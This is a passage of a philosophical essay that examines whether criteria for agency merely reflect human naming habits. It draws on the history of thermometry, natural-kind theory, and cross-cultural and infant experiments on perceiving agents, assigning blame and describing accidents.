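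This comparison shows that the researchers mostly left accountability out, but not that they were wrong to do so. Timaite and Castelle consider agency meaningless without accountability. One could reply that the word "agency" covers both being accountable and controlling one's own behaviour. A bacterium steers towards sugar whether or not anyone blames it, and an experimenter can test how well it steers without asking whether people hold it accountable. Communities that disagreed about whom to blame could therefore still agree about which things control their own behaviour.

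If agency is a status that people confer, it is also hard to explain how the practice began. Conferring a status is an action, so whoever confers agency seems to be an agent already. Members of a community might avoid this problem by conferring agency on one another all at once, as they might recognise one another's property. But they would first need to be able to notice what others do and respond to it for reasons, and most people would already call creatures that can do this agents.

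A relational view can still include elements that apply across cultures. Timaite and Castelle call Enfield and Kockelman's scheme "more culturally universal" than the definitions they criticise. If it is, people everywhere could use its two dimensions and still reach different verdicts about who is accountable, because local practices are part of what the scheme measures.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, makes the more modest proposal that we remain agnostic about what goes on inside other beings and ascribe "virtual" agency to them according to how they appear to us. He thinks people already do this. A court cannot inspect what was in a defendant's mind at the time of the crime, so it relies on how the defendant behaved and seems, although some reconstructions of the crime are better than others.

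Coeckelbergh's standard of appearance is explicitly human. He says we are justified in ascribing virtual moral agency to non-humans to the extent that they seem similar to us. Intelligent octopuses who applied the same policy with octopuses as the standard would presumably reach different verdicts. The criterion's results therefore depend on who applies it. But Coeckelbergh is asking how we should treat robots and animals, and he deliberately leaves open which of them really are agents.

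He also criticises Floridi and Sanders for supposing that they have avoided a human point of view by speaking of "systems". He points out that people build systems and decide which combinations of things to call one. This is true, but people also decided which combinations of atoms to call molecules, and chemists can still be mistaken about which molecules are in a glass of water.

### A missing premise

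The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 4. Suppose English speakers began to use the word "leg" for tails as well. They would truthfully say that dogs have five legs, but dogs would still have four legs in our sense of the word. Similarly, if everyone started calling storms agents, that would not change whether storms meet an existing criterion. New naming habits would matter only if people used them to write a new criterion.

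The argument therefore needs a further premise, such as that people who began with different examples would arrive at conflicting criteria, and that nothing they learned afterwards would resolve the conflict. This premise is false of temperature but true of weeds, since two gardeners could know everything about a plant's biology and still disagree about whether it is a weed.

### How thermometers came to correct the hand

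The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists learned to measure temperature without a correct thermometer to compare their instruments with. They started from how warm things felt. People trusted early thermometers because the readings were higher in things that felt hot and lower in things that felt cold, and they would have rejected an instrument that did the reverse.

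Once people trusted thermometers, they used them to correct judgements based on sensation. On a cold morning, an iron railing feels much colder than a wooden bench, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The iron feels colder because it conducts heat away from the hand faster than wood does. So people stopped relying on the paradigm cases that had justified the first thermometers, and relied instead on a theory that explained why they had misjudged those cases.

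Felt warmth was too crude to settle finer questions. If an instrument maker marks the freezing and boiling points of water on a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, and divides the space between the marks evenly, the two agree at both marks but disagree in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to choose between types of thermometer without assuming a theory of heat, by requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass failed this test at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities.

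William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without relying on any particular substance. Imagine an ideal engine, with no friction or other waste, that takes heat Q₁ from a hot body and gives heat Q₂ to a cold one. The ratio of the two bodies' temperatures is:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Beings with much colder hands than ours would have begun with different judgements about what is warm. They could still have arrived at this ratio, so a criterion can start from one group's sensations without depending on them in the end.

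Criteria of agency have so far been like mercury and alcohol thermometers, which agree at the points used to calibrate them but differ in between. The criteria agree that a healthy adult human is an agent and a rock is not, because researchers designed them to give those answers. They disagree about cases in between. A bacterium that swims towards food, for example, meets the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but may fail the causal test of Kenton and colleagues.

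Researchers could adapt Regnault's method by giving many people the same criterion and the same unfamiliar systems, and checking whether they reach the same verdicts. The thermometer blueprint example indicated that the causal test should produce agreement if everyone uses the same variables, but much less if they choose their own. If a criterion produced agreement even when people chose their own variables, that advantage wouldn't come from anyone's naming habits. Agreement would not be enough, however. Chang's history makes clear that air thermometers were accepted partly because people could use them to build a successful theory of heat.

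### Names that follow the samples

Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), developed an account of words such as "gold" and "water" that would explain how people with different examples can be talking about the same thing. Suppose a community introduces the word "gold" by pointing to some rings and coins. On this account, the word applies to whatever has the same underlying structure as most of those samples, even if nobody yet knows what the structure is. If one of the coins turns out to be brass, it was never gold, even if everyone called it gold. If another community introduced its own word by pointing to nuggets in a river, both words would refer to the element with 79 protons in its nucleus.

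Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water and fills the lakes, but has a different chemical composition. He argued that this liquid isn't water, and wasn't in 1750 either, when no one on Earth could have told the difference.

Sims (2019), in *The essence of agency is discovered, not defined*, argues that the concept of an agent works in this way. According to the developmental psychology he cites, infants first pick out agents through an unconscious mechanism that uses a primitive concept of an agent. He argues that this concept refers to agents directly, without a description that they have to satisfy. He then considers three ways the primitive concept could relate to the adult one, and concludes by elimination that both refer to the same things. If he is right, philosophers should stop trying to define action by analysing the concept, and look to the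 relevant sciences to find out what agents are.

This would weaken premise 3, because the earliest samples would be things infants respond to before they can call anything an agent. The samples would still come from human psychology, but not from the customs of a particular group.

Infants and adults can also make mistakes about the samples. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation in which two triangles and a disc move around a box. Most viewers described the shapes as characters who chase and bully one another. Sims says these viewers are not completely wrong, since an agent made the animation, but he accepts that the mechanism may respond when no agent is present. He replies that the cases it gets right could still fix what the concept refers to. This assumes that there is already a fact about which cases are right, but if agency has no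 underlying structure, nothing makes some of the infants' responses correct and others mistaken.

Samples also share many structures at once. A person, a dog and a bee are all animals, contain carbon and steer towards goals. Pointing at them does not reveal which of these we mean, so the problem of rival rules arises again. Contrasting cases help by excluding some candidates. If we say that a corpse is not an agent, "agent" cannot mean "thing that contains carbon". But no finite list of contrasts would exclude every alternative, and somebody's interests may have to settle which of the remaining structures we mean.

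Samples can also have nothing important in common. Putnam's example was jade, a name people had long used for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. "Agent" might similarly turn out to cover two different kinds of thing, organisms and machines.

*The essence of mentalistic agents* (Nichols, 2017) argues that people treat being an agent with a mind as having an essence that is not tied to any particular traits. This may explain why we readily imagine that very strange creatures could be agents. However, people have also attributed hidden essences to social castes, so their expectation that agents have an essence is weak evidence that one exists.

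### Properties that occur together

Agents do not need an exact counterpart of gold's 79 protons to form a natural kind, a grouping that reflects real shared structure and so supports prediction. Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. A member of such a kind can lack some of the properties, and the kind's boundaries can be vague.

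de Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, applies this account to diseases. The symptoms of a disease, its biological signs, its response to treatment and its likely course tend to go together, and she argues that the underlying disease process is the mechanism responsible. This is why a doctor who recognises a few symptoms of malaria can predict which drugs will help. A patient without a fever may still have malaria, because the definition does not require every symptom.

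If agency is a cluster of this kind, learning that something has a few of the typical properties should let us predict others. Such predictions work well for organisms. If we discover a tiny object that swims towards sugar, we can reasonably expect it to have a membrane, repair itself and eventually reproduce, because its metabolism and evolutionary history connect these properties. Such predictions fail for artefacts. A thermostat corrects for changes in temperature, but we would be wrong to expect it to repair itself.

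One could conclude that the real kind is *organism*, and that writers who begin with living examples have described it under another name. Okasha, a philosopher of biology, raised a related doubt when he told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems to be only a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability of organisms to respond to the same stimulus in different ways. DiFrisco and his colleague Richard Gawne have called biological agency "a concept without a research program". Sultan disagrees, and regards the claim that agency is widespread among organisms as a testable hypothesis. Henry Potter, who works on the same question, suggested looking for ways to measure several dimensions of agency separately. If those dimensions rose and fell together across many species, this would be good evidence for a cluster.

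Other accounts of agency could extend beyond organisms. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) explain agency in terms of hierarchical structures, control and how these relate to goal-directedness. They begin from the common view of agency as a property of living systems, but such a structure could in principle exist in silicon. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, distinguishes constitutive accounts, which locate agency in a system's organisation, from dynamical accounts, which concern the pattern of its activity. On a dynamical account, a bacterium and a machine could both be agents even if they shared no internal mechanism. A shared pattern can support some predictions, such as that both will find another route if we block the first, but fewer than a shared mechanism would.

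So there appear to be at least two real groupings: things that maintain themselves and things that correct for disturbances. Bacteria belong to both, while thermostats belong only to the second. Our interests may determine which grouping we call "agents", but not what belongs to each.

### Weeds, games and art

Weeds are a more complicated comparison than they first appear, because ecologists also use "weedy" to describe species that spread from one habitat to another without being especially well adapted to any of them. Whether a species is weedy in this sense doesn't depend on what gardeners want. Ecologists started with a word for plants that annoy people and found a real pattern among many of those plants. Their definition excludes some plants that gardeners may call weeds, such as a rare orchid growing in a vegetable patch.

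The word "agent" may similarly keep one sense, which would vary with our practices, for beings that we hold accountable, and acquire another for systems that control themselves in a specified way. The argument from naming would then succeed only for the first sense.

Some philosophers doubt that research will find any such pattern. Elijah Millgram thinks that "agent" and "action" may be like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, "game". Chess, football and patience resemble one another in various ways, but no feature is common to all games. Millgram points out that interesting claims about what every action involves keep turning out to have exceptions. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, replies that these failures may only mean that nobody has found the right account yet. We can be fairly sure that games have no hidden nature because people invented them, but the dispute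 is about whether agency has one.

Millgram also compares agency to computer programming. Programmers once wrote code without self-contained modules, and the modular style had to be invented. It would be silly to argue about which style code must follow to count as a program. Millgram thinks ways of organising action are inventions too, and that we should ask which ones are worth building. If so, current paradigm cases of agency could be a poor guide to future agents, regardless of who chose those cases.

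Walden concludes instead from these arguments that agency is "essentially contested", as art is. Critics who disagree about whether a pile of bricks is art give reasons and sometimes change their minds, so they are not simply reporting their tastes. But they do not expect an experiment to settle the question, and they are partly arguing about what art should be. If agency is like art, the extra premise that the argument from naming needs is partly right. Communities with different examples might never converge, although each could learn from the other's reasons. This view is plausible for the kind of agency that moral philosophers discuss, but less plausible for bacteria, whose behaviour does not seem to raise any question about how to live.

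### Insects as the standard example

Ross proposed in *Why people are atypical agents* that insects should replace people as the standard example of an agent, so that we could apply the concept more consistently. His later work on economics makes his reasons clearer.

Ross describes an economic agent as anything that has a consistent set of preferences. Its preferences must be transitive, so if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z. Its choices must also be consistent over time. If it gives up y and pays a cost c to get x, it never gives up x and pays c to get y. A woman who swaps her tea and 10p for a coffee, and then swaps the coffee and 10p for the same tea, breaks this rule and is 20p poorer.

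People often behave like this, because they change their minds and their choices depend on how the options are presented. Ross therefore does not identify economic agents with people. If a person's preferences change, he counts the result as a different agent, so one human life may contain many. Firms, households and whole countries can be agents too. So can starfish, which have no brains but pursue prey and flee from predators in ways that respond sensibly to their circumstances. He says economists care whether behaviour changes consistently as things become scarcer or more plentiful, whatever the mechanism. A rock fails this test because nothing it does depends on what is scarce.

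In one respect, this avoids premise 3, that the paradigm cases are what some human group already calls agents. Few people asked for an example of an agent would say "a starfish". Ross lets a theory select the examples and demotes the ones people started with, much as physicists demoted the hand.

However, the theory also has a human history. In 1871, the economist William Stanley Jevons had in mind a human consumer trying to satisfy his wants, and later economists removed the human features one at a time. Ross also says that the economic agent is whatever concept of a competing or interacting unit is most useful in models of markets and networks. Since economists are humans who chose to study markets, one could say that Ross has replaced the habits of ordinary speakers with those of a profession.

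Unlike a gardener's wishes, which determine what counts as a weed, these habits do not determine what counts as an agent. Economists choose to ask whether an animal's preferences are consistent, but they can be wrong about the answer. In 1994 the biologist Sharoni Shafir reported that some honeybees had intransitive preferences among artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of nectar. If most insects were like this, they would be poor examples of agents by Ross's own standard, regardless of how economists felt about them.

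A more serious problem is that the standard may be too easy to meet. If every change of preference can count as the arrival of a new agent, no behaviour is inconsistent, and the standard fits whatever a system does, much like the reward of zero. The woman with the tea would be two perfectly rational agents, one after the other. Ross needs some limit on how freely an observer can divide behaviour among agents, and economists' practice suggests one. They treat a household as a single agent until this gives bad predictions or bad policy, and then model the husband and wife separately. For Ross, an economist may call anything an agent if it meets the formal conditions and doing so helps her models predict and explain.

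Ross also doubts that people everywhere have the same idea of what a person is like. Critics of economics often contrast the cold calculators in its models with real people, whom they take to be warm, sentimental and impulsive. He considers this picture of people ethnocentric, a product of Western romantic humanism rather than a typical view of human nature. If he is right, two groups that both chose "a person" as their paradigm agent might still look for different features when judging whether other things are agents.

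## What varies and what does not across human cultures

Whether human groups look for different features in agents is partly a question of fact. Psychologists, anthropologists and linguists have collected evidence on it, but they have measured different things under the name of agency. A person can *detect* an agent from the way something moves. She can *class* things as agents or non-agents, for instance by telling a researcher that some stones are alive. She can *describe* an event with or without mentioning who did it. And she can *give weight to intention* when she blames someone. People who agree on one of these may disagree on another. For example, two jurors may both see that a driver swerved to avoid a dog, but disagree about how far this excuses him.

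### Detecting agents from movement

Heider and Simmel's film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc. The shapes have no faces or limbs and make no sound. Heider and Simmel asked 34 American students to write down what happened, and only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living things, usually people. Heider and Simmel then asked another 36 students what the shapes were like as characters. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, 35 of them thought the large triangle was mean, and they used words such as "quarrelsome" and "bad-tempered". Asking about the triangle's character assumes that it has one, so the first group's descriptions are better evidence that people spontaneously see agents in the film.

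Later researchers identified movements that have this effect. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) lists starting to move without being touched, changing speed, and changing direction, particularly to avoid a barrier. A single shape on an empty background can be enough. In one experiment, a short line that changed direction looked more alive if it also turned to point the way it was going. Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, describes such impressions as fast, automatic and irresistible. They can also be wrong. Torabian and Grossman mention a display in which arrows that move at random but keep pointing at a target look like wolves chasing a sheep.

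*Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005) tested whether adults in Berlin interpret movement in the same way as Shuar adults, who hunt and grow crops in Amazonian Ecuador. Pairs of German players made the displays by steering two arrowheads around a screen from separate rooms. The researchers gave them only a label for what to do, such as "chasing", and a third player had to guess the label from the movements. All three earned one Deutschmark for each correct guess, which gave the pair a reason to make their movements clear. The researchers kept the 24 recordings that judges had classified most accurately.

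Twelve other German adults sorted these recordings into chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding and playing. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The Shuar participants had an easier task, with shorter clips, dots instead of arrowheads, and a choice between two labels at a time. The 23 Shuar adults got 79% right and 40 German adults got 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both groups made similar mistakes, and most often mistook other interactions for play. The Shuar participants had hardly ever used a computer, and many were surprised to see dots moving on the screen.

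A score of 79% with two options is less impressive than it may seem. Someone who knew the answer for 58% of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would score:

0.58 + 0.42 × 1/2 = 0.79

By the same reasoning, the Germans who had six options and longer clips knew the answer about 70% of the time and guessed the rest, which gives their accuracy of 75% (0.70 + 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.75). The match between the Shuar and the Germans is more striking than either group's accuracy. The German judges had no advantage, as they should have had if the players had relied on hints that only Germans would understand, such as the way characters chase one another in German cartoons.

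However, nobody in this experiment had to decide whether the dots were agents. Participants always chose between two labels that described things agents do, and they could not answer that the dots were drifting passively. *The rediscovery of Fritz Heider's early social cognition* argues that we have to identify something as a person rather than a thing before we can perceive its mental states. The experimenters had in effect made this identification for their participants.

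Participants could also have answered many of the questions without thinking about goals. On average, the chasing arrowheads moved at about 740 pixels per second and the following ones at about 137, so participants could usually have distinguished chasing from following by speed alone. Barrett and colleagues report that simple rules of this kind can match adult accuracy. People in Berlin and Ecuador would still have to know that chasers tend to be fast, so the results are good evidence that they agree about what chasing looks like. In a more direct test, people in several cultures would watch a mix of dots that people had steered and dots that followed the path of a leaf or a falling stone, then say which dots were trying to do something.

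### Recognising a body or a feeling

Other experiments use displays in which a few points of light mark the joints and feet of a walking body. In *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies*, Pica, Jackson and colleagues (2011) showed them to Mundurucu people in a remote part of the Brazilian Amazon, who had no previous experience of such animations. The walker was a person, a cat or a pigeon, walking on the spot among 100 flickering dots. In each of two experiments, eighteen Mundurucu and eighteen Americans judged whether it faced left or right, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

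In some trials, the researchers turned the walker upside down. In others, they scrambled it by moving its dots to random positions and putting them out of step with one another. Each dot kept its own pattern of movement, but no body was visible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The scrambled walkers were the right way up and appeared for one second.

| Display | Mundurucu | Americans |
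|---|---|---|
| Whole walker, upright | 98 | 100 |
| Whole walker, upside down | 55 | 78 |
| Scrambled pigeon | 74 | 96 |
| Scrambled cat | 66 | 80 |
| Scrambled person | 63 | 65 |

The Mundurucu participants were nearly perfect with upright walkers the first time they saw them. Both they and the American participants could often tell which way a scrambled walker faced, and both groups did best with the pigeon. Pica and colleagues suggest that human vision includes a mechanism for detecting living creatures, perhaps from the way feet speed up and slow down as they rise and fall. They call the ability universal, but two populations are limited evidence for that. The Americans also did better on several displays, which suggests that practice or familiarity with screens matters too.

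Recognising the movement of a living body is different from recognising an agent. The experimenters told participants that they would see people and animals, and asked only which way each figure was facing. A woman with Parkinson's tremors moves as only a living body does, but on the account of Barandiaran and colleagues her tremors are not actions. Heider and Simmel's large triangle has no body, yet viewers think it is trying to catch the other shapes. Recognising walking would help anyone looking for agents, because most things that walk are agents, but it would not help with the triangle.

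Emotions are a little closer to agency, since angry or frightened people usually want something. In *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures*, Parkinson and colleagues (2017) showed Western point-light displays of emotion to people in a remote Kreung village in Cambodia. The villagers either described freely what they saw or chose from five answers, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Parkinson and colleagues report that across these tasks the villagers recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride more often than chance, but not love. Americans also matched films of Kreung expressions to the right emotions more often than chance.

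*Beyond Face Value* (Witkower, Hill and colleagues, 2021) summarises the same research less favourably, saying that the 16 Kreung participants reliably identified anger from the moving points but did not do significantly better than chance with fear or sadness. The two summaries may refer to different tasks, and a sample of 16 could easily miss a modest ability. In their own, larger study, Witkower and colleagues asked 113 adults in a Mayangna community in Nicaragua to pick out the sad, angry or frightened person from four photographs with blurred faces. Participants chose the expected photograph 86% of the time for sadness, 73% for anger and 47% for fear, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When asked for the frightened person, they chose the sad one 40% of the time.

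These results make it likely that people can read some feelings from the bodies of strangers from unfamiliar cultures. But the participants knew they were looking at people, so the experiments cannot show whether people from different cultures agree about which things have feelings or goals.

### Stones, monkeys and manioc

Anthropologists have described much greater differences in what people class as agents. In the 1930s, A. Irving Hallowell worked with Ojibwe speakers along the Berens River in Canada. Ojibwe grammar divides nouns into animate and inanimate, and the word for "stone" is animate. In a 1960 essay, Hallowell recalled asking an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and replied, "No! But *some* are."

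His answer shows that grammar is a poor guide to what people believe, just as the feminine gender of the French word for "table" doesn't reveal what the French think about tables. Hallowell wrote that Ojibwe speakers, like him, did not ordinarily expect stones to move, but they thought some stones could and had heard of cases. In their stories, one stone had rolled after the leader of a ceremony, and another had opened its mouth when he tapped it with a knife.

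Hallowell and the old man may have used the same criterion for agency but had different beliefs about the facts. The stones in these stories move by themselves and respond to what people do, and most of the criteria discussed so far are based on these kinds of behaviour. A geologist who saw a stone follow someone uphill would also start to wonder what it was trying to do, at least once she had ruled out ordinary physical causes.

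The same explanation may apply to thunder, which Hallowell's informants attributed to great birds. He noted that thunder occurs in the region during roughly the same months that migratory birds are there. People who disagree about whether birds or electrical discharges cause thunder can still agree that birds are agents and electrical discharges are not.

The French anthropologist Philippe Descola thinks that such differences go deeper than beliefs about particular stones. In *Beyond Nature and Culture* (2005), he classifies outlooks by whether they attribute to other beings an inner life like ours and a physical nature like ours. In what he calls naturalism, the prevailing outlook in the modern West, animals are physically like us but lack our kind of inner life. In animism, many animals and plants have an inner life like ours but very different bodies. The Achuar of Ecuador, among whom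 Descola lived in the 1970s, think that woolly monkeys and manioc plants have souls and can communicate with people. They do not think this of most insects and fish, or of pebbles and rivers.

The Achuar are neighbours of the Shuar and speak a closely related language. If the Shuar have views about plants similar to the Achuar's, they may disagree with Berliners about whether a manioc plant can have wishes, even though both groups interpret moving dots the same way. So people who agree about movement need not agree about what is an agent.

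Descola's description is compatible with a shared criterion. If people everywhere ask whether a being has an inner life like theirs, the Achuar and the French could mean the same thing by the question and give different answers. Yet the two groups also differ about what counts as evidence. An Achuar man may learn what an animal wants from a dream in which it speaks to him, whereas a French zoologist would not treat her dreams as evidence about animals. Both could accept "it communicates with us" as a test of agency and get different results because they admit different observations. In Floridi and Sanders's terms, they would be working at different levels of abstraction.

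Some psychologists think that the criteria for agency themselves differ between cultures. *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García, 2017) compared Ngöbe adults in Panama with American college students. The Ngöbe participants attributed more agency to plants and other natural things that are not animals, while the students attributed more to complex artefacts. In explaining their answers, the students tended to treat agency as a human capacity that requires consciousness, and the Ngöbe participants tended to look for directed interaction with other things. The researchers therefore think the Ngöbe have a distinct theory of agency, based on communication and on relations in nature, and they reject the common view that people who attribute agency to plants are extending a universal idea of the mind too far.

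This is better evidence than Hallowell's stories that people in different cultures use different criteria, because the researchers asked for reasons as well as verdicts. But people do not always know which rule they follow, and the two groups may also have had different beliefs about what plants do. To test whether such beliefs explain the disagreement, researchers could describe an imaginary object in full, including how it would respond to every change in its surroundings, and ask both groups whether it acts for a goal. If they still disagreed, different beliefs about the object's behaviour could not be the reason. The Ngöbe standard, as the researchers describe it, is closer to a behavioural criterion than the students' is, because an observer can see directed interaction but not consciousness.

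People may agree more about animals than about plants and stones. Max Planck Society's *How people see animals* reports a large study in which adults and children from a wide range of societies held surprisingly consistent views. Many assumed that animals can think and feel, but did not attribute human-like thoughts to them. This fits neither of Descola's outlooks neatly, since an animist should expect an animal's inner life to be much like ours.

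### Who broke the vase?

Languages differ in how often their speakers mention the person who caused an accident. In *Constructing agency* (2010), Caitlin Fausey, Lera Boroditsky and colleagues showed people short videos of someone causing something to happen, on purpose or by accident. English and Japanese speakers described the deliberate events similarly, mostly with sentences like "She broke the vase". For the accidents, English speakers used this kind of sentence more often than Japanese speakers, who were more likely to say something like "The vase broke".

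Memory followed the same pattern. In a task that required no descriptions, both groups remembered equally well who had acted on purpose, but English speakers better remembered who had caused the accidents. Fausey and Boroditsky reported a similar difference between English and Spanish speakers in 2011. In another experiment in the 2010 paper, changing the language that participants were exposed to during the task changed what they remembered, so language may be part of the cause.

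Linguists use "agent" for whoever does what the verb describes, even by accident. A woman who knocks over a vase with her elbow is the agent in "She broke the vase", although breaking it served no goal of hers. The speakers therefore differed only about events that were not goal-directed. A Japanese speaker who forgets which woman broke the vase does not think that nobody broke it, or that the woman is not an agent. These experiments show which details people tend to notice and remember, and a researcher worried about missing such details could watch the recording again.

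The linguist Anna Wierzbicka makes the much bolder claim that every language has words or phrases for a small set of basic meanings, from which speakers can build all the others. The list that she and Cliff Goddard developed has about 65 entries, including "someone", "do", "want" and "happen". If she is right, people could express a rough criterion of agency in any language, such as "this someone does something because this someone wants something".

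"Want" has been among the disputed entries. In 2008 Olesya Khanina surveyed several dozen languages and concluded that many have no word just for wanting, because the nearest word also means something like "love", "need" or "say". Goddard and Wierzbicka replied in 2010 that a word can have several separate meanings, and that "want" is one meaning of the nearest word in each of these languages. This reply makes their claim harder to refute, since a language would be a counterexample only if none of its words could mean "want". They try to avoid this problem by using grammar to show that the meanings are separate. In 2009 Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson criticised the search for universals more generally, arguing that linguists find exceptions to most proposed universals of language once they examine enough languages.

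The dispute has limited bearing on agency, because people without a separate word for wanting can still notice that a dog is trying to get at the meat. English speakers can likewise plan for the day after tomorrow without a common word for it. People who share the words can also apply them to different things. An Ojibwe speaker might call a stone that answered her "someone", while a geologist would call it "something".

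### Blame for accidents

H. Clark Barrett, the anthropologist who had tested the Shuar participants, later led a study of how 322 people in ten societies judge wrongdoing (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016, *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*). Eight of the societies were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Participants were presented with short stories in which the main character stole a bag, hit someone, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose, and in others by accident, for instance because he mistook the bag for his own. Further versions gave him a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and what others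 would think of him. These questions have no correct answers, so the ratings cannot be compared with a chance level.

Overall, an intention or motive multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. For example, if half the participants rated an accident above a certain level, about 83% would rate a deliberate act above it. The factor was about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. Intention had the largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

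Even on Yasawa, people seem to consider what others are trying to do. The researchers also told stories in which a man hit someone in self-defence, or to get to a bucket and put out a fire. Participants in virtually every society, including Yasawa, judged him much less harshly in these cases. It is hard to see why the fire would make a difference if they ignored his aim.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) argues that the weight people give to intention depends mainly on the situation. In many regions of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related, but the same people distinguish sharply between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose. Americans disregard intention when they judge someone for breaking a speed limit. Where water is scarce,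 people may think that anyone who puts anything in a well should have made sure it was safe. Although the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea say that nobody can know another person's mind, Ku Waru parents and children refer to lying and deceit more often than comparable pairs of North Americans do.

These examples are persuasive, but the statistics from the ten societies do not support the importance of the situation as clearly as Barrett and Saxe suggest. They point out that the interaction between story and society explained about twice as much variation as the interaction between intention and society (0.64 against 0.26). However, the larger figure measures how differently societies judged theft, poisoning and the rest, whether or not anyone intended them. A more relevant figure is 0.23, which measures how far the effect of intention depended on the combination of story and society, and this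 is about the same as 0.26. Some societies therefore seem to give intention more weight overall, and societies also seem to differ about which offences it matters for.

Participants who condemned a man for accidentally poisoning a well did not doubt that he was an agent. Participants disagreed about what he was accountable for, and Timaite and Castelle consider accountability essential to agency.

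### How the evidence affects the argument from naming

Premise 4 of the argument was that other groups could name and sort things differently. The accounts of the Ojibwe, the Achuar and the Ngöbe show that human groups do. But the argument also needed the premise that nothing people learned later would resolve their conflicts, and the evidence for that is mixed. Hallowell's old man seemed willing to judge stones by what they did, so he and a geologist might agree if they watched the same stone for long enough. If the Ngöbe and the American students have different criteria, they might still disagree after watching the same plant.

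The experiments on accidents and memory are relevant to premise 1, that a criterion needs a chosen set of observables, because they suggest that a person's language can influence which details she remembers. Wierzbicka's universals, if they exist, would limit the variation that premise 4 allows, since every group could at least say that someone did something because they wanted something. The differences in blame support the conclusion that verdicts depend on human practice, but only for criteria that include accountability. None of this research tests premise 2, which concerns how people who propose criteria check them against examples.

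The Shuar and German results count against premise 3, that the paradigm cases are just things that some group already calls agents. If people with different customs see the same chases and fights in a few moving dots, some of their earliest examples of agents may come from perception, before anyone has named them. The Mundurucu results are weaker evidence for this because they concern living bodies. But everyone in these experiments had human eyes and a human brain, so any perceptions they share could still be peculiar to our species.

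## Whether other species pick out the same agents

To find out whether these perceptions are unique to humans, researchers have shown similar displays to other animals and to infants. Animals and infants cannot describe what they see, so researchers measure what they approach, turn towards or watch for longest. These measurements can show that a subject tells two displays apart, but not what it takes them to be.

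### What each cue is evidence for

Most of these experiments use movement. The main cues bear on different conditions for agency, and things that few people would call agents can produce all of them:

| Cue | Condition it bears on | Non-agent that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to move unaided | Source of action | Leaf in a light wind |
| Changing speed or direction unaided | Source of action | Marble reaching a slope |
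| Joints moving as parts of one body | Boundary | Puppet |
| Taking an efficient path round an obstacle | Goals, and adjusting action to them | Stream flowing round a stone |
| Reacting to something at a distance | Adjusting action to goals | Compass needle near a magnet |

Parovel traces the first cue to Aristotle, who thought that animals differ from other things because they move themselves. She adds that some researchers now doubt self-movement is enough. An animal that responds only to the first two cues would treat a Parkinson's tremor and a deliberate wave of the hand alike.

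### Infants and the jumping ball

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), by György Gergely and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on efficient paths. They showed one-year-olds an animation in which a ball jumped over a barrier to reach another ball, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. Then they removed the barrier. In one test the ball made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to its target.

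The infants looked longer at the jump, which no longer served any purpose, than at the straight path. If they had remembered only the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because that movement was new. Infants who had first seen the ball jump when the barrier was not in its way did not show this difference. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes the theory that grew out of this work, on which infants treat the end of a movement as its goal only if the movement is an efficient way to get there. It also reports that infants of six to eight months looked longer at a reach that needlessly moved other objects aside than at one that snaked round an obstacle as no real arm could. They were apparently not just comparing what they saw with how human bodies move.

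A newer experiment supports the basic result. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 one-year-olds looked longer at a character who took an unnecessary detour. The data were about 324 times as probable if infants look longer at inefficient movements as if they do not (the Bayes factor). But another experiment in the same series did not support the idea that infants understand helping as making another character better off. Infants may therefore recognise that a shape is trying to get somewhere without understanding everything that adults see in such films.

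Related findings have been less secure. In 2002 Gergely and two colleagues reported that 14-month-olds copied an odd action only if the adult had freely chosen it. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012), Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues got the opposite pattern by changing how eye-catching the surroundings were, and suggested that the infants had been distracted. Distraction is a less likely explanation of the 1995 result, because the comparison group saw the same tests.

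By their first birthday, however, infants have watched people walk round a great deal of furniture. They may have learned to expect efficient movement.

### Chicks that have never seen anything

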